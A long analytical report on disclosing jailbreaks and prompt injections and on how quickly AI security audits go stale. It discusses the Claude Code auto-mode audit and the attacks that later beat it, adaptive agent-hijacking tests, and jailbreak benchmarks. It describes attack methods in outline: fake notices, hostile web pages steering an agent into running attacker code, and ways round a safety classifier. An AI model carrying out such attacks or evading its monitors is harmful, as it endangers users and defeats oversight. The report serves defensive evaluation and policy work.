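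But an attack often stops working because somebody told the developer about it, and the fix takes time. OpenAI needed about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak after Radware reported it. If Radware had published the details the same day, anyone could have used the attack during those weeks.

A fix also protects only the models that receive it. Some companies keep older versions in their products, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026, lets the nonprofit evaluator withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially if they concern open-weight models that nobody can feasibly patch.

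Attack methods also keep working longer than the specific texts they produce. Researchers had discussed promising rewards and threatening punishment for years, and both still worked in the Arena. Withholding code no longer gives much protection, since Fang and colleagues' agents turned papers into working jailbreaks in 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help people misuse known jailbreaks at scale and call for responsible release practices, but they have made its code public.

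Keeping a flaw secret is less useful when other people are likely to find it too. Anthropic used to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw it had reported in another organization's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) writes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will discover the same flaw.

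A hypothetical example shows why a shorter wait makes sense. Suppose someone else used to have a 10% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days. If AI makes such discoveries four times as frequent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%. Shortening the wait to 30 days lowers it to 1 − 0.9^(4/3) ≈ 13%, close to the original 10%.

The same reasoning probably applies to prompt injections, since Gemini 4 Argon attacked almost as well without a list of known strategies. But a shorter wait helps only if the developer can produce a fix in that time.

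### What it costs to withhold an attack

Kurakin and colleagues could rerun almost none of the earlier adaptive attackers. They accept that the fears of misuse keeping these tools private are legitimate. But without the tools, a tester has to build a new attacker for each model. If that attacker fails, the tester can't tell whether the model has improved or the new attacker is worse than the old one.

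Such a failure can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Luna looked unbreakable until Yin and colleagues changed how an existing method trains its attacker, which they could do only because they had access to the method.

In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues accept that somebody could misuse their automated attacks, but argue that keeping the results private would be more dangerous, because developers would go on deploying defenses that only look robust. Their paper describes the methods and includes examples of successful attacks. They also ask researchers who propose a defense to release its code and give people an easy way to attack it.

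The case is stronger for publishing attack methods than for publishing large collections of working attack texts. Developers can learn from the method and a few examples that a defense is weak, and other researchers can use the method to test the next defense. A large collection of texts that work on current products helps less with either task, and attackers can use it immediately.

### What researchers have released

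Many researchers publish part of their material and restrict the rest. *ADVERSA* (2026) studies how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, and *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) studies weaknesses between the stages of language model systems. Both papers withhold their most dangerous prompts. Dziemian and colleagues divided the Arena's data among several groups.

| Source | Public | Restricted |
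|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Test software and 95 attacks | Participating developers get the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models; the UK and US government institutes get everything |
| *ADVERSA* | Results and general strategies | Researchers can ask the author for the exact prompts |
| *Unvalidated Trust* | Test procedure, scoring rules and redacted prompts | Reviewers and affected providers get full transcripts |
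| Transluce | Severe flaws, usually within 60 days of telling the developer | Transluce may keep some attack texts to itself |

All 95 of the Arena's public attacks worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and none transferred to a closed model. This protects the users of hosted products, but not people who run Qwen themselves. It also makes the attacks nearly useless for testing new closed models, because they already failed on the closed models of 2025 and another failure in 2027 would not show progress. The organizers ran each attack only once per model, so a few might occasionally work on a closed model.

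Dividing the attacks among developers also has a drawback. Under the sharing rules, OpenAI gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but not the 44 that broke Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 transferred best to other models and are among the most dangerous to OpenAI's.

Outsiders can ask the organizers to run the full benchmark for them. This gives them a score without releasing the attacks or adding them to a model's training data. However, outsiders have to trust a test they can't inspect, and they can use it only as long as the organizers are willing to run it.

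*ADVERSA* did not notify any developer, because the successful strategies were already widely known. But a familiar strategy can still produce a prompt that a developer's safeguards miss, and the exact wording would help the developer test a fix. *Unvalidated Trust* gave affected providers the full transcripts for this purpose. A provider can rerun them after each update to see whether an old problem has returned.

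Transluce may keep some attack texts even from the developer, to check whether a fix works. Suppose a tester has 40 fake notices that make a model add the word "marmalade" to an email summary, and gives the developer 30 of them. After the next update, none of the 30 works, but seven of the other ten still do. The developer has taught the model to recognize particular notices, but the method still works. If the tester had handed over all 40, the fix would have looked complete.

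### Where can a researcher report an attack?

In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. This is called coordinated disclosure. When a flaw affects several vendors, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center can inform them all.

Jailbreaks often fall outside this system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

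The problem extends beyond the largest companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI-related risks.

Google has argued that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The evidence partly supports both sides. Developers have blocked particular jailbreaks within weeks, but the underlying weakness can remain after the fix.

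OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to software flaws in its products, which gives each flaw a permanent entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities, but its policy excludes jailbreaks. The only record of a jailbreak may therefore be a social media post or a confidential report.

The rules on publication also differ widely, even within one company:

| Policy | When can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell other affected developers? |
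|---|---|---|
| Transluce, severe flaws | Usually within 60 days of telling the developer | Yes |
| Anthropic's program for hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| OpenAI's program for weapons-related jailbreaks | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings | Unclear |

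Secrecy is easier to justify for chemical and biological weapons, where a working jailbreak could help someone cause mass harm. But a confidentiality agreement with no end date also hides facts that are safe to publish, such as how many universal jailbreaks people found and how long each one took to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for governments and for other developers whose models have the same flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he has professional experience of these rules and an interest in changing them.

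Developers also judge for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often by unpublished standards. Anthropic has proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021, as an example. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers new information, while a model that explains it now mostly repeats what is already public. A severity rating can therefore go out of date as more information becomes public.

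### One report for many developers

The same attack often works on several companies' models, but developers rarely share the reports they receive. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* (2026). The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Researchers told the team that they often had to enter much the same information in several forms.

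FLARE-AI is their open-source alternative. A researcher fills in one form with up to 30 questions, six of them required, and the software turns the answers into a standard report. The researcher can then send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centers could label reports by topic and let organizations subscribe. Meta, for example, could receive every report labeled "Llama 3.3". It also recommends legal protection for people who attack AI systems in good faith.

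Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse. It would rate each jailbreak, inform all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited period. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. These statistics would help fill the gap in evidence on how long attacks last, because they would include cases that nobody writes a paper about.

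The main obstacle is that participation would be voluntary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may prefer not to acknowledge reports, since a record of a known flaw could help someone sue them for negligence. A clearinghouse would also have to store working attacks, which FLARE-AI avoids.

### Fewer new jailbreaks and more retests

Better reporting won't help much if most reports describe minor variations on known attacks. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando's post for the 2025 ICLR conference, compares jailbreak research to the competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Researchers already know that role-play and encoded requests can get past a model's training, so they learn little from another fictional scenario or code. Rando also sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets around the latest patch.

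He thinks a paper is worthwhile if it breaks a defense that its designers claim is robust, reveals a new kind of weakness, or examines a new kind of system. As evidence that small improvements matter little, he notes that researchers still test defenses with the original GCG attack, not with its slightly better successors.

In his post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando also answers colleagues' objections. Some say that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge. He largely agrees, but would rather these newcomers worked on more promising problems. Others point out that models are becoming harder to break. He attributes most of that progress to the many components around closed models, and warns that the secrecy around these systems makes the underlying problem harder to study.

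His advice is better suited to research on how models fail than to research on whether products are safe. ZombieAgent was a modest variation on ShadowLeak, but it showed ChatGPT's users that the first fix hadn't solved the problem. Rerunning an old attack on a new model is the only way to learn whether the old finding still holds, even though it reveals no new weakness. Such results may fit better in a shared program or benchmark than in separate papers.

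Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold further competitions and update their benchmark every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. They also want to test models with thinking both on and off. Fang and colleagues suggest a system that automatically adds newly published attacks and defenses. They warn that a malicious paper could contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it.

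Regular updates slow saturation but make scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 5% in spring and its successor scores 3% on new scenarios in summer, the summer test may have been easier. Fang and colleagues therefore propose numbered releases with tests that allow comparison with earlier results. A competition could similarly include some of the previous round's models and scenarios in each new round.

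### What a paper should report

Some papers already include much of the information needed for a retest. Kurakin and colleagues give results for two query budgets and say which defenses were off and whether the attacker could see the target's reasoning. They also include the instructions for generating their test scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues publish their judge's instructions and explain that they chose its passing score from experience in earlier competitions, without tuning it on the new data.

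Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model version and how the researcher accessed it, but most of the 12 reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Just two include a question about whether the flaw is already public.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and access route (website, programming interface or another company's product) | A provider can change a model without changing its name, and products may add their own protections |
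| First and last day of testing | The paper may come out months later, after an update |
| Which filters and other defenses were on | If the attack later fails, testers need to know whether the model or a filter stopped it |
| System prompt and tools | Changing the system prompt alone can greatly change the success rate |
| The attacker's model, starting strategies and view of the target | A later test may use a stronger attacker |
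| Success rates at several budgets | A later test may allow fewer or more attempts |
| Default values, retry rules and exact prompt format | Without them, a rebuilt attack may fail because of a mistake in the rebuilding |
| The judge, its passing score and its error rates | A stricter judge can make a model look safer |
| Success rate when the same texts run again on the same model | This is the baseline for a later replay, since many attacks fail the second time by chance |
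| Results on an open-weight model | Its weights don't change, so a different result later points to a change in the test |
| When each developer received the attack, and when it became public | The developer may have trained later models on it |
| Who holds any withheld texts, and a digital fingerprint of the file | Later testers can ask for the texts and confirm that they have the same ones |

The core of such a record for the "marmalade" attack might take only a few sentences. The researcher tested a dated version of Model 1 from March 3 to March 7, with the product's filters on. Fake notices succeeded in 31 of 100 scenarios within ten attempts and in 44 within fifty. When the researcher reran the successful texts, 70% worked again. The developer received the successful texts on March 9, and the paper came out on May 8.

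If a tester replays the saved texts on Model 3 and 7% of them work, the fair comparison is with 70%, not 100%. To find out whether the method still works, the tester can write new notices for Model 3, allow fifty attempts per scenario, and compare the result with the original 44.

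## How long does a security audit stay valid?

A security audit stays valid until the product, its setting or the known attacks change enough to alter the result. For an agent, that can happen within weeks. In the summer of 2026, a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded no successful prompt injection in 720 attempts. Within six weeks of the date of the tested version, two independent researchers each published an attack that succeeded in at least 60% of their trials.

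### A test in which nothing got through

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In its older default mode, it asks the user to approve individual commands. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026.

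Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports that decision with evidence that includes a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Its testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the version of Claude Code current on July 17. The attacks aimed at serious harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

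The testers had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they measured how well those attacks transfer to Opus 5. They did not look for new attacks on it.

The test also shows little about what auto mode adds. The average attack success rate on the newest Claude models was only 0.09% even with auto mode's checks switched off. If all three models faced the full set, that would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance.

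The comparison with Codex may have been out of date on the day it appeared. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review a week earlier, which could change the result.

### Two attacks in August

On August 12, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded in six of ten trials. The trials used a later version of Claude Code than the audited one.

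Two weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) tested how the 0.00% held up against a targeted attack. In his test, the user asks Claude Code to summarize a website. The site makes the usual way of reading the page fail, then arranges the material so that each sensible next step brings the agent closer to running the attacker's code, without telling it to do anything harmful. At one point Claude correctly refuses to run a suspicious program, and the attack relies on that refusal.

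Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant succeeded in three and four of five, respectively. These rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in five is about 15% to 95%, but even a 15% success rate would be a serious failure for a default setting.

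In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command because the classifier could not distinguish drastic repairs from attacks.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was working as designed. Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real security boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and limiting its network access. Rehberger finds this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00% result. Crosley considers Anthropic's answer honest, but thinks the company should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

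Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never reads and follows an attacker's instructions. He preferred the term "confused environment attack". An accurate audit of prompt injections can therefore still miss a way for a hostile web page to take over the agent.

Another part of Anthropic's evidence is unaffected. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Nobody has tested whether a person approving each step would have stopped Rehberger's attack, so auto mode may still be safer than manual approval for most users.

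### What zero successes can rule out

As with the jailbreaks that scored 0% on 50 requests, a result of zero leaves room for a true success rate above zero. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of no success falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. An attack that fails once will probably fail again on the same model, so repeat runs add less information than new scenarios would. The bound is 3/720, or about 0.42%, if all 720 attempts are independent, and 3/72, or about 4.2%, if only the 72 scenarios count as independent.

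If an operator's agent meets 500 hostile pages of this kind in a year, the result is compatible with up to about two successful attacks under the first assumption and 21 under the second.

Neither bound applies to Rehberger's attack, because both treat the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks the product will face, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. About 3,000 independent scenarios of the same kind without a successful attack would lower the bound to 0.1%, but the audit could still contain nothing like his attack.

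If Trajectory Labs had included it as a 73rd scenario, its six successes in ten runs would have raised the overall attack success rate to only 6 in 730, or 0.8%. That headline figure would still have looked good, and readers would have had to check the list of scenarios to find the most important result.

### From 11% to 81% on the same agent

The US government had found a similar gap in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then about three months old and among the most resistant on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest attack included in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time.

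CAISI and AISI then developed attacks specifically for this model. They wrote the attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, about seven times the rate in the standard test. An auditor who ran only the standard test would have reported an accurate figure but greatly understated the danger. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly where the agent will be used.

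CAISI draws four lessons for evaluators. The main one is to design new attacks for each new system, a need that later tests of defenses against adaptive attackers also showed. The second is to keep extending shared benchmarks. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding attacker goals, such as running a downloaded program, stealing all of a user's cloud files and sending personalized phishing emails. They often got the agent to carry out these goals.

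The third lesson is to report results for each goal separately. Across five goals, the average success rate was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average doesn't show that the script was both likely to succeed and very damaging. The fourth is to repeat the attempts. With 25 attempts at each goal, the average rose from 57% to 80%.

### A standard procedure for repeated tests

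If every auditor designs a new test, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the product or the test. MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, has tried to standardize the whole procedure for testing jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first complete results.

To choose models, MLCommons ranks eligible open-weight models by their downloads over the previous month and takes at most one per company in each of two size classes. It chooses 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 areas such as violent crime and privacy. Each model answers the plain requests and then versions rewritten with known jailbreak methods.

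An automated judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on two questions: whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and whether it gives practical help. In most areas, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. In an earlier release, version 0.5, the increase was 19.8 points for text models. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the releases.

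The same model could also get a different grade if a later release uses a different reference model for grading. Most grades depend on the model's rate of unsafe replies divided by the reference model's. "Good", for example, means a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's.

The judge also makes errors. On a set of human-labeled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if the models were perfectly safe, and it reported 18.65% under attack. The labeled replies must have been harder to judge or different in some other way, so they can't be used to correct the published rates.

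The data MLCommons keeps private may be more useful for future audits than what it publishes. It withholds the attacks so that developers can't train on them, and it stores every prompt, reply and score for authorized auditors. A later team could rescore the old replies with a better judge, but it may not be able to rerun every model. MLCommons lost two of the ten models it originally selected because the company hosting them changed its service.

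Version 1.0 covers single messages to a model and no agents, so it could not have replaced the Claude Code test.

### What do current rules require?

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security commitments combine fixed dates with triggers (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

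According to the law firm BCLP, developers must repeat the assessment behind their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that they are following it. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They reassess the risks before updating the Model Report, the document in which they justify the release to the EU's AI Office.

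A developer must normally update this report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. This exception makes sense for dangers that come from the model's own abilities, but less sense for resistance to attack, which can fall without any change to the model, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The code also calls for an update when new evidence undermines an old evaluation. A published attack could count as such evidence, but someone has to look for the attack first.

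Developers can sometimes use one model's evaluation in place of another's. They normally need independent external evaluators, but they can claim an exemption if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says similarity depends on comparable benchmark results and on characteristics such as architecture. Showing this usually takes inside information, so developers most often compare a model with another of their own. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers of similarly safe or safer models also don't have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports.

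Similar general benchmark scores are poor evidence that two models are equally resistant to attack, as the Arena showed. Even models from one family can differ widely, as the Llama models did in Wei and colleagues' tests. An exemption would be better justified if both models had been tested against the same new attacks.

The code also leaves many agent attacks to the developer's judgment. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. A hijacked email assistant that leaks one user's messages doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

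Certification of finished products comes closer to that case. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a one-year certificate and requires outside technical tests at least every three months. This limits how old the test results can get, but three months is longer than the time between the Claude Code test and the first published attacks on auto mode.

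### One visit or continuing access

An auditor who tests again after a fix can learn more than a single test shows. For two weeks, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier missed. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

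The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If Apollo had replayed only the attacks the old classifier missed, it would have seen the improvement but not the new misses.

Two developers have since let outside evaluators stay longer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

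OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

| | One-time audit | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | One version over a short period | Successive versions, some before release |
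| Learns about a change | When the developer announces it | Often as the developer makes it |
| Can retest a fix | Only under a new agreement | As part of the normal work |
| Main risk | The result goes out of date unnoticed | The evaluators become too close to the developer |

Continuing access should make it easier to notice when an old result no longer holds, but both arrangements are too new to show how well they work. They also depend on the developer's permission, and if the developer asks for a delay, that could hold up the news that an earlier result has expired. Evaluators embedded at a model developer also don't see how thousands of customers have set up their own agents, so a company that adds a payment tool to a hosted model still has to test that combination itself.

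### Expiry by date or by event

An expiry date is easy to check and hard to dispute, and it leads to a retest even if nobody noticed that the product had changed. But the date doesn't depend on when the product changes, so a one-year certificate can become misleading in its first month or force a company to retest a system that hasn't changed.

An event-based rule links the retest to the cause. Different events call for different tests:

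| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | The whole audit, with attacks developed for the new model |
| New tool or data source | Scenarios that use it, with goals that it makes possible |
| New system prompt, filter or permission setting | Saved attacks, including those that used to fail |
| New public attack | The same method, adapted to the product |
| Much stronger model available to attackers | The adaptive attacks, with that model as the attacker |

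The obvious objection is that such events never stop. Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.205 on July 17 to 2.1.259 on September 2. If the developer released every number in between, that is more than one release a day. Fully auditing each one would be impossible, but some mattered. Crosley reports that one, released days after Rehberger's post, narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. It is unclear from the release notes whether this would have stopped his attack. His success rates, like the 0.00%, now describe an older version.

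Changes can also occur without appearing in the version history. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps. Anthropic says its published test data are specific to Claude Code, so the 0.00% figure doesn't cover those apps.

A simple model shows how the two rules compare. Suppose that changes big enough to overturn an audit arrive at random, on average once every four months. A retest after a known change takes half a month, while a scheduled audit is ready on its due date. With λ changes per month and T months between scheduled audits, the share of time with a current audit is:

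(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table compares a case in which the operator knows about every change with one in which half go unnoticed.

| Rule | Every change known | Half of changes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 32% (1 audit a year) | 32% (1 audit a year) |
| Every 3 months | 70% (4 audits) | 70% (4 audits) |
| After each known change | 89% (2.7 audits) | 47% (1.4 audits) |
| After each known change, and after 3 months at most | 89% (5.1 audits) | 79% (4.5 audits) |

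If the operator knows about every change, event-based retests are better than quarterly ones and cost less, and a date limit only adds work. If half of the changes go unnoticed, event-based retests alone do worse than quarterly ones, and combining them with a date limit works best. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar for other rates of change.

A model could realistically change without the customer noticing. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of models offered as cloud services. Customers usually can't verify a reseller's claim that it provides a particular company's model. Protections against a dishonest provider that rely on cryptography or special hardware all need the provider's cooperation. The review also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, none of which addresses this problem from the customer's side.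 A customer can ask for a contract that specifies a dated model version and advance notice of model changes, but may have to take the provider's word for both.

Deciding which events require a new audit is also difficult, because a developer that would have to pay for the audit has a reason to call a change minor. The auditor can reduce this problem by listing those events in the original report, before anyone knows which change will come next.

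Cost is also a fair objection, especially for small companies. Automated tests like FAR.AI's cost less than skilled human attackers, so an operator could run saved attacks automatically on every release and pay for new human attacks only after a major event or when the date limit arrives. The saved attacks won't find new weaknesses, but they can show that a fix has stopped working.

Frequent retests also use up test material, because a developer can train on scenarios it has seen. One reason Rehberger restricted access to his test website and hid part of its address was so that he could use it in future tests. An auditor can withhold some attacks for the same reason, which Transluce's policy allows.

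An audit can last longer if it covers something that changes less often. If an auditor confirms that an agent can reach only websites on an approved list, a new model or a more persuasive attack doesn't affect that result. The code that enforces the limit can still have bugs, though. A September release of Claude Code fixed one that let the agent reach a forbidden site if somebody wrote the site's address slightly differently.
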